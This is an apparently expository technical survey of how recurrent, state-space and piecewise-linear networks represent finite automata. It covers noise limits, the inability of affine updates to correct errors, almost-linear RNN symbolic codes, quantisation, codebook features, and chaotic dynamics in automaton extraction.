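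Noise restores the conclusion because it rules out the ever smaller intervals used in the counterexample. Suppose noise can move the hidden state to any point within $\varepsilon$. After a string $u$, the hidden state could then be anywhere in some ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and likewise after a string $v$. If $u$ and $v$ are not equivalent in Myhill and Nerode's sense, some ending requires a different answer after $u$ than after $v$. Their balls can't overlap, because the network would have to give both answers from any shared point. A bounded space has room for only finitely many disjoint balls of the same size, so there are finitely many classes of strings, and a finite automaton can do the task.

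### Bounded noise and Gaussian noise

This argument requires a network that never makes a mistake. Maass and Orponen required only that the network answer correctly with probability at least $1/2 + \rho$, where $\rho$ is positive and the same for strings of every length. They also allowed nearly any continuous distribution of noise. They proved that even under these weaker conditions, a network can recognise only regular languages.

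The result can't be tightened for bounded noise, because every regular language has some positive noise level below which a suitable recurrent network recognises it without error.

Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, so large deviations are rare but always possible. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that this prevents a network from recognising many regular languages. However weak the noise, the network can recognise a language only if, for some fixed $r$, the last $r$ letters of any string at least that long determine whether it belongs to the language. So it can recognise the strings that end in 0, but not parity or the strings that begin with 0.

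Their proof uses a condition named after the mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin. Gaussian noise can carry the hidden state from anywhere to anywhere. In each step there is therefore a probability of at least some $c > 0$ that the next hidden state comes from one fixed distribution, regardless of the current state. When that happens, the network loses everything it had kept from the past. After $r$ more letters, the chance that a difference between two histories has survived is at most

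$(1 - c)^r$

If two input histories end in the same $r$ letters, their probabilities of acceptance differ by at most $(1-c)^r$. If one should be accepted and the other rejected, those probabilities must differ by at least $2\rho$. So once $(1-c)^r$ is smaller than $2\rho$, the letters before the last $r$ can no longer affect the answer.

The theorem is about strings of unlimited length, and $c$ can be tiny. As a rough model, suppose noise flips the sign of the parity network's hidden state with probability $p$ at each step, independently. After $n$ steps, the answer is right with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}(1-2p)^n$. If $p$ is one in a million, this probability is 99.9% after 1,000 letters and 57% after a million. Rounding errors on a digital computer are also bounded as long as the activations are, so the theorem on bounded noise is more relevant for most trained networks.

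Recurrent networks with Gaussian noise can recognise the same languages as definite memory machines, so this noise imposes the same limit as contraction across the whole state space.

### Why an affine update cannot correct errors

Many recent sequence models update their hidden state with a map of the form

$F_x(h) = A(x)h + b(x)$

The update is affine in the hidden state $h$ because the matrix $A(x)$ and the vector $b(x)$ may depend on the input but not on $h$. Composing two affine maps gives another affine map, so a computer can process long stretches of input in parallel. This class of models includes linear attention and state-space models such as Mamba.

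Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, proved that an affine update can't both preserve an automaton's states exactly and correct errors between them. Take an input sequence $s$ that brings every state of the automaton back to itself, such as 11 for parity. Let $c_g$ be the hidden vector that represents the state $g$. The effect of the whole sequence is again an affine map, $F_s(h) = A_s h + b_s$, and it must return each $c_g$ to itself. Subtracting this equation for one state from the same equation for another removes $b_s$ and leaves

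$A_s(c_g - c_{g'}) = c_g - c_{g'}$

So $A_s$ acts as the identity on every linear combination of differences between states. If an error $\delta$ is such a combination, then $F_s(c_g + \delta) = c_g + \delta$, and the error is unchanged. The matrix may shrink errors in other directions, but correction would be needed in the directions that distinguish the states.

For a single unit, a graph shows the proof. An affine map's graph is a straight line, so if the map fixes two points, the line meets the diagonal twice. It must then be the diagonal, and the map fixes every point. The graph of $\tanh(3h)$ bends, so it can cross the diagonal with a shallow slope at both −0.995 and 0.995 and be steep in between.

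A trained network may use several hidden vectors for one state, as in many of the automata that van Rossem and Saxe extracted. Chung and colleagues extend the theorem to this case by applying the same argument to the average of each state's vectors. The extension requires that the map preserve the distribution of these vectors, and it gives no information about two states whose averages are the same.

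Mamba can't meet the theorem's condition exactly. Its matrix is diagonal, with entries strictly between 0 and 1, so it shrinks existing errors and the differences between states by the same factors. Any new error is then larger relative to those differences.

### Thirteen models on three tasks

Chung and colleagues trained eleven affine models and two models with state-dependent updates to track sequences of operations from a group. A group is a set of operations that can all be undone, and in which performing any two in succession has the same effect as a single operation in the set. After each input, the model had to give the combined effect of all the operations so far. The groups were $C_2$ (parity), $C_6$ (counting modulo 6) and $S_3$ (the six ways to rearrange three objects). The order of the operations matters only in $S_3$.

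Chung and colleagues trained each model on sequences that gradually grew from length 2 to length 60. They then tested it at lengths 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000, and recorded the greatest length at which it was at least 90% accurate. The table shows the best of 81 runs with different settings and random seeds, first for one recurrent layer and then for two. A dash means the model failed to learn the training lengths, and 60 means it learned them but failed every longer test.

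| Model | $C_2$ | $C_6$ | $S_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Simple AUSSM | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Negative Mamba | 1000 / 1000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| Linear RNN | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Token-gated RNN | 1000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1000 |
| Gated DeltaNet, KDA and Gated DeltaNet-2 (each) | 1000 / 1000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
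| Gated DeltaProduct | 1000 / 1000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| tanh RNN | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |
| State-gated RNN | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 | 1000 / 1000 |

The last two rows show the state-dependent models. The tanh RNN is Elman's simple recurrent network, and the state-gated RNN multiplies its activations by factors that depend on the hidden state. Both reached 1,000 with all three random seeds in every setting. The token-gated RNN is nearly the same as the state-gated one, but its factors depend only on the input, which makes it affine.

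*M²RNN* (2026) reports a similar contrast on $S_3$ after training at length 128. Gated DeltaProduct was almost perfect up to length 256 and then failed, while a GRU and the paper's own nonlinear network were at least 99.5% accurate up to 512, the longest length tested.

Stability over long inputs depends partly on the network's nonlinearity. Chung and colleagues replaced the tanh in the simple recurrent network with other functions and tested each on $S_3$. Networks with ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, reached length 1,000, as did networks with any of three functions that compare pairs of values. Networks with either of two functions that only rescale the whole vector failed. Chung and colleagues suggest, without a formal proof, that rescaling treats the directions between states too uniformly to correct errors.

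They also injected a small random error into the one-layer models at step 20 of an $S_3$ sequence. In the tanh RNN, about five millionths of the error remained at step 1,000. In Mamba, about a quarter remained at step 60. The token-gated RNN had enlarged the error by a factor of roughly 400 billion by step 500, yet it was still at least 90% accurate on sequences of that length. The distances between its states had also grown, and an error's size matters mainly relative to those distances.

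### Spread and separation

A better measure compares the two. Chung and colleagues group the hidden states at step $t$ by the correct state of the automaton and look at them as the readout does, after multiplication by its weights. Let $R(t)$ be the average distance of a vector from the centre of its group, and $M(t)$ the smallest distance between two centres. The distinguishability ratio is

$q(t) = R(t) / M(t)$

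As long as $q(t)$ is below 1/2, a vector at the average distance from its own centre is closer to that centre than to any other.

On $S_3$, the two state-dependent models stayed below 1/2 throughout, while Mamba and Mamba-3 were above it from the start. Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN started below 1/2, and each rose past it before its accuracy fell below 90%. Across 107 runs of various models, the crossing time predicted the longest input the model could handle, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales.

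The ratio typically crosses the threshold of 1/2 before the model fails. At the greatest length that a model could handle, the median ratio was 0.97, so the readout still worked with far more spread than the threshold suggests. Thresholds of 1, 2 and 4 predicted failure about as well as 1/2 did. We should also expect the ratio to correlate fairly strongly with failure, since it is computed from the same vectors that the readout uses to choose its answer.

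Measuring the spread separately by direction gives a more specific fit to the theorem. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated RNN, most of the early spread lay outside the directions that distinguish the states. Near the length at which each model failed, most of the spread lay within those directions. In the state-dependent models, the spread within those directions stayed small.

Trained affine models don't preserve the states exactly, so each return to a state adds a small new error to those already there. If these errors point in a consistent direction and add $\bar\eta$ per step on average, as seen by the readout, the ratio reaches a threshold $\tau$ after about

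$T \approx \tau M / \|\bar\eta\|$

steps. Suppose a network counts modulo 6 by turning a vector through 60° for each 1, and training has produced 60.1° instead. The angle is wrong by another 0.1° after every 1. The states are 60° apart, so after 300 1s the vector is halfway to the wrong state. Tests up to length 200 would find nothing wrong.

### The affine models that reached 1,000

Seven of the eleven affine models reached length 1,000 on parity with at least one of the two depths. Chung and colleagues explain this with the map $h \to -h$, under which an error never grows. With only two states, an error can also be large without changing the answer. If the states are evenly spaced on a circle, the angle can be off by up to 90° with two states but only 30° with six. Success on parity therefore shows that the errors stayed within this margin, but it is weak evidence that the model corrects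 them.

The token-gated RNN also reached 1,000 on $S_3$, with two layers. This is the strongest affine result in the table, but it was not reliable, averaging 467 over three seeds with the same settings. It is also a doubtful counterexample to the theorem, because the first layer's hidden state affects the second layer's input, and so the factors by which the second layer multiplies its activations. The combined update is therefore not affine, even though each layer's update is affine for a given input. With one layer, the best affine result on $S_3$ was 500.

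In these models, a partition can hold for more than ten times the training length without error correction. The theorem rules out recovery from errors, but how soon this matters depends on how fast a particular model accumulates them.

### Drift that training adds

Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, traced the accumulation in one type of affine network to a single term, the vector $b(x)$ that the usual version adds at every step. In these networks, the matrix for each letter is a product of reflections, which preserve all distances. Howe trained networks with and without $b(x)$ on sequences of length 32 and tested them at position 512. The tasks were parity and three harder ones that involve following one object as four or five objects change places.

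With the added vector, median accuracy at position 512 was 50% on parity, which is chance, and between 20% and 26% on the harder tasks. Without it, median accuracy was 100% on all four tasks, if the network had enough reflections per letter to represent the task. Both versions are affine and neither can correct errors in the directions that matter, but without the vector the errors were too small to reduce accuracy within 512 steps.

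Training seems to create the drift even when the task can be solved without it. Howe built exact solutions by hand for parity and one of the five-object tasks, set the added vector to zero, and continued training. The vector grew, and accuracy at position 512 fell to 50% on parity and 23% on the five-object task. This is hard to explain with the unexplored states hypothesis, since the networks started from a solution that already worked at every length tested.

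Networks trained with the vector had often still learned the correct automaton. When Howe removed the vector from 20 networks that had just enough reflections for their task, 18 became accurate at position 512 without further training. Among networks with more reflections than they needed, removing the vector worked in only one or two of five on parity. In a network that can be repaired this way, the reflections alone carry out the right transitions, but an extraction from long runs with the vector still in place would find blurred regions.

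Counting modulo 3 was an exception. Even without the added vector, median accuracy at position 512 was close to chance. Howe does not settle on a reason, but points out that this task needs only one rotation, whose angle can vary continuously. A slightly wrong angle would produce the same kind of drift as the 60.1° rotation in the example above.

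## Networks whose partition is built in

Extraction methods look for regions in the hidden states of networks that were trained without regard to such regions. Some researchers instead use architectures that determine the regions. In piecewise-linear networks, the units divide the space of hidden states into pieces. Other networks round every hidden state to one of finitely many values.

### The almost-linear network

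Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, describe a network of $M$ units, of which only $P$ are nonlinear. It learns from recordings of some system, such as a beating heart, and then generates similar behaviour on its own, without input. Its update is

$h_t = A h_{t-1} + W\Phi(h_{t-1}) + b$

The matrix $A$ is diagonal, so it contains only each unit's direct effect on itself. $W$ is a full matrix and $b$ is a constant vector. The function $\Phi$ leaves the first $M - P$ components unchanged and sets any negative values among the last $P$ to zero. These last $P$ units are called rectified.

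Once we know which rectified units are positive, $\Phi$ does nothing more than multiply by a diagonal matrix $D_s$. This matrix has a 0 for each negative rectified unit and a 1 for every other unit. The update is then affine:

$h_t = (A + W D_s)\, h_{t-1} + b$

Each of the $P$ rectified units is either positive or negative, which gives $2^P$ patterns $s$. Each pattern is the symbol for one region of the space of hidden states, and the regions have flat boundaries where a rectified unit equals zero. Two rectified units give four regions, and 20 give about a million.

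The smallest example has one unit, which is rectified, with $A = 1.5$, $W = -3$ and $b = 1$. When $h$ is negative ("off"), the next state is $1.5h + 1$. When $h$ is positive ("on"), it is $-1.5h + 1$. Starting from 0.2, the trajectory is 0.2, 0.7, −0.05, 0.925, −0.3875, and its itinerary is on, on, off, on, off.

Brenner and colleagues draw transition graphs only for the attractor, the set on which trajectories settle. They draw an arrow from one region to another if some hidden state on the attractor moves from the first to the second. In practice, they run the network for 100,000 steps, discard the first 1,000, and record the transitions that occur. The attractor of the one-unit network is the interval from −0.5 to 1. The only arrow from *off* leads to *on*, while arrows from *on* lead to both regions.

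Unlike a k-means cluster, each of these regions has an exact meaning for the network, because its symbol determines which affine map applies next.

### Matching trajectories to symbol sequences

Brenner and colleagues state three theorems about these symbols. A trajectory converges to a fixed point exactly when its symbols eventually stop changing, converges to a cycle of length $p$ exactly when they eventually repeat with period $p$, and is aperiodic exactly when they never become periodic. The theorems assume that trajectories do not diverge to infinity and that the network is hyperbolic in each region, which here means that no matrix $A + W D_s$ has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1. They do not cover hidden states that lie exactly on a boundary.

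One half of the fixed-point theorem is easy to prove. A trajectory that converges to a point inside a region eventually stays in that region, so its symbol stops changing.

For the other half, suppose the symbol has stopped changing, so that every later step applies the same affine map. Since 1 is not an eigenvalue of its matrix, the map has exactly one fixed point $h^*$, and each step multiplies the difference $h_t - h^*$ by that matrix. By hyperbolicity, this difference is the sum of a part that shrinks and a part that grows. The growing part must be zero, or the trajectory would go to infinity. The other part shrinks to zero, so the trajectory converges to $h^*$. In the one-unit network, the fixed point in *on* is 0.4, and each step there multiplies the distance from it by 1.5, so a trajectory can stay in *on* forever only if it lands exactly on 0.4.

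The proof for cycles applies the same reasoning to $p$ steps at once, whose matrix is a product of $p$ matrices. But a product of hyperbolic matrices need not be hyperbolic, so the stated assumptions are slightly too weak. A network with a linear unit $x$ and a rectified unit $y$ shows the problem:

$x_t = 0.5\,x_{t-1} + \max(0, y_{t-1})$

$y_t = 0.4\,x_{t-1} - 4\,y_{t-1} + 3.8\max(0, y_{t-1}) - 1.1$

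The eigenvalues are 0.5 and −4 when $y$ is negative, and about 0.87 and −0.57 when it is positive. No trajectory runs off to infinity. The points (3, 4.5) and (6, −0.8) form a cycle of length two, but the product of the two matrices has complex eigenvalues of absolute value 1. A trajectory that starts nearby, at (3.1, 4.5), alternates between the two regions forever, so its symbols have period 2. However, every second hidden state moves around a small ellipse without ever repeating, so the trajectory approaches no cycle.

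The theorems hold if we also assume that the product of the matrices around every repeating pattern of symbols is hyperbolic. This assumption fails only if the weights happen to satisfy an exact equation, so a trained network will hardly ever violate it. But a network may come close to violating it, and then we can't tell from a run of ordinary length whether the trajectory is converging to a cycle.

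The theorems match types of behaviour rather than individual trajectories. All trajectories that stay in one region while converging to a stable fixed point there have the same itinerary, so the regions need not form a generating partition.

### Sequences that the graph allows by mistake

The regions need not form a Markov partition either, because an arrow from one region to another means only that the image of the first meets the second, not that it covers it. The graph can therefore allow sequences that no trajectory follows.

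In the one-unit network, the graph allows the sequence *off*, *on*, *on*, *off*. But on the attractor, the state after *off* is at least 0.25, so the state after that is at most 0.625. The network can return to *off* only from a state above 2/3, so the full sequence never occurs, although each of its steps does.

No finite graph describes this network's itineraries exactly, even if several nodes can carry the same symbol. In the long run, the number of possible blocks grows by a factor of 1.5, the steepness of the map, for each added symbol. In a finite graph, the corresponding factor is an eigenvalue of a matrix of whole numbers. Such an eigenvalue is either a whole number or irrational, so it can't be 3/2. Even a single rectified unit can therefore produce a set of itineraries that is neither a shift of finite type nor sofic.

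Brenner and colleagues refer to a shift of finite type in their main text but are more cautious in the appendix. They write that the regions would ideally form a Markov partition, but this might require too fine a division, so they settle for what the three theorems provide.

### Chaotic systems, heartbeats and brain scans

Brenner and colleagues first tested the network on two standard chaotic systems, in which nearby trajectories separate exponentially fast. Trajectories of the Lorenz system, a simple model of convection in the atmosphere, circle within one of two lobes and switch irregularly between them. Trajectories of the Rössler system spiral outwards in a plane, then rise sharply out of it and return.

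With two rectified units, the network reproduced the overall structure of the Lorenz system and used three of its four regions. For the Rössler system, one rectified unit and two regions were enough. The smallest piecewise-linear models of the two systems, which Amaral, Letellier and Aguirre built by hand in 2006, also have three and two regions, respectively.

In the Lorenz network, each lobe has a region with an unstable spiral point, and a third region between them sends trajectories to one lobe or the other. The transition graph shows the third region's role clearly. The Rössler graph is less informative because it has all four possible arrows, which rule out no sequence. We have to look at the affine maps to see why the Rössler network is chaotic. In one region, trajectories spiral away from an unstable point until they cross into the other region, which sends them back after about half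 a turn.

The results were also reproducible across 20 trainings. The regions covered nearly the same parts of the attractor and had nearly the same fixed points and largest eigenvalues, and the transition graph was always the same. This is good evidence that the small networks' regions reflect the system rather than accidents of training. In ordinary piecewise-linear networks, where every unit is rectified, the regions varied strongly from one training to the next.

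These minimal networks do not capture the full geometry and timing of the attractors. A network with ten rectified units matched the Rössler attractor almost perfectly, but its trajectory visited 45 regions, four of which covered 80% of the data. Making the network more accurate therefore makes its graph harder for a person to read, although the trajectory spends little time in most of the extra regions.

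Two rectified units and three regions were enough to reproduce the nearly periodic signal in recordings of a human heart. The network's largest Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby trajectories separate, was 1.96 per second, compared with 2.19 for the recording. One region consistently captured the Q wave, the small dip before the main spike of a heartbeat.

Brain imaging data were harder to model. The recordings had only 360 time points per person, taken during three cognitive tasks and periods of rest or instruction. Networks with three rectified units often reproduced the activity reasonably well. Networks with two had trouble generating realistic long-term activity on their own, so Brenner and colleagues reset them to the data every seven steps. With these resets, the four regions matched the four stages of the experiment at 78% of time points, on average. This match is less convincing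 because the training had also taught the two rectified units to predict the stage, and Brenner and colleagues chose the pairing of regions and stages that fitted best. They regard validating minimal models of real data as an open problem.

### Merging redundant regions

Training a network with few rectified units often fails even when a good solution exists. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, therefore start with ten rectified units and then replace some of them with linear ones. Each replacement removes that unit's boundary and merges the regions on either side.

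An affine map has at most one fixed point, apart from degenerate cases, so a system with $Q$ fixed points needs at least $Q$ regions. Tamura and Tanaka therefore never merge two regions that contain different fixed points. They then retrain the network while gradually making the selected units linear.

The tests used chaotic systems with several scrolls or wings, and memory tasks in which the network must hold two or three bits until an input pulse changes them. The table shows how often each approach produced a minimal model. The rate for direct training comes from a network with few rectified units.

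| Task | Fixed points | Direct training | Merging and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system, 4 wings | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| Memory, 2 bits | 9 | 48% | 92% |
| Memory, 3 bits | 27 | 29% | 78% |

A model with the right number of fixed points can still have the wrong dynamics. The retrained models of the Dadras system recovered only 22% of its fixed points at the correct positions. The original ten-unit networks had already misplaced some of them, and merging can't correct those errors.

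A merged graph is also only a candidate until retraining succeeds. Making a unit linear changes the update, so the new network's arrows may differ from the original's. Retraining rearranged the arrows in some of the Chua models. We also can't discard a region just because it has no fixed point. The smallest graph for the Dadras system had six regions for five fixed points, and the sixth region may be needed to direct trajectories between the others.

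Noise in the data can make it unclear which region a hidden state near a boundary belongs to. Herz, Durstewitz and Koppe (2026), in *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes*, built a probabilistic version of the almost-linear network that accounts for this uncertainty. They started from 12 networks trained on the Lorenz system and adjusted the weights to make short stretches of data more probable. The networks then assigned higher probability to new data, but their long-run behaviour got worse. They contracted too strongly, and their largest Lyapunov exponent was far below the correct value. A good fit to short stretches is therefore weak evidence that a network's regions describe the long-run dynamics.

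### Almost-linear networks with input

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) add an input term to the update and train the network on sequence tasks. The regions keep their exact meaning because the symbol still determines the matrix. The three theorems no longer apply because they concern networks without input.

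In one task, the network reads eight symbols from an alphabet of four, waits 200 steps, and then must reproduce them. One rectified unit was often enough for perfect recall. In a network that Brenner and Koppe examined closely, the hidden state was in one region while the network read and reproduced the symbols, and in the other during the delay.

A single on-or-off symbol can't distinguish the 65,536 possible sequences. The network stored the sequence in the exact position of its hidden state within the region, so the itinerary shows when the network is storing something but not what it is storing. These two regions would not work as states of an automaton, because hidden states in the same region lead to different outputs.

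The same happened when a network had to add two marked numbers from a long list. A network with two rectified units changed region only at the two marked positions, and the hidden state's position within a region again encoded the running total. The regions hardly mattered for judging whether film reviews were positive or negative. A fully linear network did about as well as one with 100 rectified units, and nearly all the variation in its hidden states lay along one direction.

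Regions are more informative when a task requires different responses to the same input. Brenner and Koppe trained networks on 11 short tasks, some requiring a response towards a stimulus and others a response away from it. Linear networks solved only two of the tasks. Adding a single rectified unit improved performance on nearly all of them, and the unit's one boundary separated the "towards" versions from the "away" versions. In another experiment, a network translated commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into actions. Within one part of the space, commands containing "and" and commands containing "after" started the decoder in different regions.

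The number of regions also depends on how the network is designed. On the copying task, networks in which every unit was rectified used hundreds of regions and performed worse. If a network solves a task while visiting only a few regions, then a few are enough, but another network may use more for the same task.

### Rounding hidden states during training

In a piecewise-linear network, the hidden state can still take any value within a region. In 1993, after seeing clusters become unstable on long strings, Zeng, Goodman and Smyth introduced a self-clustering network that rounds its hidden state at every step to the nearest corner of a cube. Each unit is then either 0 or 1, which makes the network a finite automaton.

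Rounding makes training difficult. Das and Mozer explain in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction* that a small change in the weights usually leaves the rounded states unchanged but occasionally makes one of them jump. The error is therefore flat in most places and discontinuous in others, so gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Their own network, DOLCE, rounds gradually. It treats each hidden state $h$ as one of finitely many true states $c_i$, blurred by noise. It calculates the probability $p(i \mid h)$ that $h$ came from $c_i$, and replaces $h$ by the weighted average

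$\tilde h = \sum_i p(i \mid h)\, c_i$

The assumed noise shrinks as the training error falls, until nearly all the weight is on a single $c_i$. A penalty also removes true states that the network does not need.

For a single unit with two equally likely true states at −1 and 1, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the weighted average is $\tanh(h/\sigma^2)$. If the variance is 1/3, this is $\tanh(3h)$, the same function that let the steeper parity network correct its errors. DOLCE thus has built-in error correction, which becomes stronger as training proceeds.

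Das and Mozer trained DOLCE on 50 to 150 strings for each Tomita language and tested it on 3,000 new ones. It made fewer errors than an ordinary recurrent network, a network with strict rounding, and a network whose hidden states they clustered only after training. They replaced all runs that failed to learn the training strings, so the comparison measures how well the networks generalise, not how reliably they train.

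DOLCE also predicted the next operation in records of software development at least three times as accurately as an ordinary recurrent network, although Das and Mozer doubted that a small automaton could describe these data. A discrete network's success is therefore only weak evidence that the process it models has finitely many states.

### Making a trained network discrete

We can also add rounding to a network that has already learned its task. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, did this for networks that play video games. They trained a small network, called a quantised bottleneck, to compress each hidden state into a few units with values of −1, 0 or 1 and to reconstruct the state from those units. A second bottleneck did the same for the features the original network computes from the screen. They inserted both into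 the original network, so that all information had to pass through them.

With $B$ three-valued units, the memory can take at most $3^B$ values. Koul and colleagues ran the new network, listed the values and transitions that occurred, and minimised the resulting machine. In Pong, three memory states and ten observation symbols were enough for perfect play. Much of the computation still happens outside this machine, in the neural network that turns each image into one of the ten symbols.

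How much we can learn about the original network from such a machine depends on whether the network's weights had to change. On small artificial tasks, a GRU usually performed perfectly immediately after the bottlenecks were inserted. This is good evidence about the original network because its weights were unchanged. The network did not need the detail that the bottlenecks removed, at least on the runs tested.

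In other cases, Koul and colleagues had to fine-tune the network after the insertion, training it to match the original's probabilities for each action. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) also describes fine-tuning by imitation. A fine-tuned network shows that some machine with this many states can do the task about as well, but not that the original network worked that way, because imitation constrains only the outputs and the hidden states can change during training.

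A failure to train a quantised network is just as hard to interpret. Koul and colleagues could not train good ones from scratch for these games, even though a three-state machine exists for Pong, so failure does not rule out a small machine. But they also expect that some networks have no compact quantised form.

A finite machine may still be too large to understand. In *A²*, Lu and Liu (2019) applied a similar method to a network that holds an underwater platform in place against strong currents. The machine had so many states that they kept only those that appeared under many different disturbances. In about 70% of test runs, the network cycled among some of these states, but Lu and Liu write that they still can't fully understand it.

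If we want a controller with provable properties, we can use the finite-state machine in place of the original network, and then we don't need to know what the network did. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses quantised bottlenecks to obtain a controller whose next memory state comes from a lookup table. Anything we prove about this controller holds even if it barely resembles the network it came from.

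### Codebook features in transformers

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) make transformer activations discrete. They give a layer a codebook, a list of vectors called codes, and replace each activation vector with the sum of the $k$ codes closest to it in direction. They then fine-tune the whole model on its original task.

They tested this on sequences from a random machine with 100 states, each of which leads to ten others with equal probability. The models receive each state as a two-digit number. The table shows the share of valid transitions in the sequences the models generated.

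| Codebooks placed after | Codes per vector ($k$) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (original model) | – | 96.8% |
| attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 1 | 63.7% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 4 | 76.3% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 16 | 91.5% |
| attention heads and feedforward blocks | 128 | 95.8% |

Tamkin and colleagues analysed the model with one code per vector in both places. They found codes in its later feedforward blocks that each stood for a single state of the machine. These codes detected their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best individual neurons. When the researchers replaced the codes for one state with those for another in all the feedforward blocks, the model's predictions shifted towards those for the new state. The shift was almost complete when they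 used codes that represented a state together with the next digit. The codes therefore help to determine what this model predicts.

But more than a third of this model's transitions were invalid, compared with about 3% for the original, so the model that is easiest to describe in symbols represents the machine much less accurately. With 128 codes per vector, performance nearly recovers, but the description is then a combination of 128 codes rather than a single symbol.

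There is also some direct evidence that fine-tuning created much of the discreteness. When Tamkin and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained only the codes to reconstruct the activations, the results were significantly worse. If the original activations had already been close to a small set of codes, training the codes alone should have worked well.

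## Chaotic dynamics and badly placed boundaries

Rounding a hidden state does little harm if later updates shrink the rounding error. But some networks amplify it because they are sensitive to initial conditions, meaning that the distance between nearby hidden states grows exponentially while the states stay in a bounded set. Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that a finite machine extracted from such a network can be an illusion.

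### A thousand points that come apart

Kolen's example is a network with three tanh units and no input. Its output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 hidden states inside a ball of radius 0.01, which most clustering programs would put in one group. All 1,000 gave the output A at the start and B one step later. At step seven the cloud of states straddled the output boundary for the first time, so some runs gave A and others B. By step ten all the runs gave the same output again. By step 17 the cloud was spreading along a sheet, and by step 50 it covered the whole attractor.

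By Kolen's standard, which is essentially Myhill–Nerode equivalence, the 1,000 points do not form a single state, because their outputs differ at step seven. A check of the first six steps would have found no difference between them.

Smaller regions delay the split but do not prevent it, because any ball on the attractor, however small, eventually spreads across the output boundary. A stricter argument uses the automaton condition, under which the symbols of a network without input must eventually settle into a repeating pattern. If such a network's outputs never do so, no finite partition of its hidden states can both satisfy the automaton condition and determine the outputs.

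### The price of one more step

Under the doubling map, each further step of prediction requires about twice as many intervals. Suppose we divide the circle into 1,000 equal intervals and know only which one contains the starting point. After $t$ steps, the possible positions fill a stretch of length $2^t/1000$. After ten steps they fill the whole circle, and knowing the starting interval no longer helps. Predicting 11 steps takes about 2,000 intervals, 12 steps about 4,000, and 30 steps about a billion. In a contracting network, the stretch would get shorter instead.

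With several directions, suppose that errors grow or shrink by a factor $\lambda_i$ per step in direction $i$. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for $T$ steps, a region can be no wider than about $\varepsilon/\lambda_i^T$ in each direction that expands. In the other directions a width of $\varepsilon$ is enough. The number of regions therefore grows like

$N(T) \approx C \prod_{\lambda_i > 1} \lambda_i^{\,T}$

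where $C$ depends on $\varepsilon$ and the size of the space. If errors double in one direction and triple in another, each further step multiplies the number of regions by six. In the network that Brenner and colleagues fitted to a heartbeat, the largest Lyapunov exponent was 1.96 per second, so each further second multiplies the number by at least $e^{1.96}$, or about seven.

This estimate assumes regions that are thin only in the directions in which errors grow. A grid of cubes needs far more regions, because all the sides of a cube have to shrink together. In a network with 100 units and a single direction in which errors double, each step doubles the number of thin regions but multiplies the number of cubes by $2^{100}$.

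For more general systems, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer (2025), in *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits*, prove a lower bound on the error of any partition with a given number of regions. They draw an arrow from one region to another whenever some point in the first moves to the second. They compare a true trajectory with all the paths along these arrows that start in the same region. The error is the squared distance from the trajectory to the farthest of these paths, averaged over time steps and starting points.

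For the doubling map they also find the smallest error that any partition can achieve. With $N$ regions and trajectories of $l$ points, it is

$D = \frac{7\,(4^l - 1)}{36\, l\, N^2}$

whenever $N$ is a multiple of $2^{l-1}$. To keep the root-mean-square error at 0.01, we need about 630 regions for trajectories of 5 points, 14,300 for 10 points and 10 million for 20 points. The number does not quite double with each step because the average includes the early steps, where the error is still small.

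The general bound rises with the entropy of the trajectories, a measure of how varied they are. For a fixed accuracy and length, the number of regions must also grow exponentially with the dimension of the state space. Systems that settle exponentially fast to a fixed point are much easier to describe, because a fixed number of regions keeps the average error below a chosen level for trajectories of any length.

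On a three-dimensional test system, ordinary cubic grids had an error about 100 times the lower bound. Some of that gap may come from the bound being too low, since Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer did not find the best partition for that system. The theory so far covers only systems without input. It also requires a partition to track the position of the state, which may be much more than is needed to describe a network's outputs.

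### Several successors can be correct

Kolen illustrates the danger with three deterministic one-dimensional maps whose itineraries look random. One is the doubling map cut into thirds, the Markov partition described earlier, in which each third has two successors. Another is the map $4x(1-x)$, cut at 0.5. It stretches each half over the whole interval, so every sequence of the two symbols occurs, and a graph with one node describes them all.

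The third map is $3.68x(1-x)$, also cut at 0.5. If we change 3.68 to about 3.6786, the itineraries on the attractor are exactly those with an odd number of right-hand symbols between successive left-hand ones. A graph with two nodes generates these itineraries.

So a region with several successors is not necessarily a sign of failure. The graph can describe exactly what the system may do, even though it does not predict the path from a particular point. Kolen is right about extraction methods that allow only one successor per region. If we keep only one arrow from each third of the circle, the resulting machine enters a loop within three steps, whereas almost every trajectory of the doubling map never repeats.

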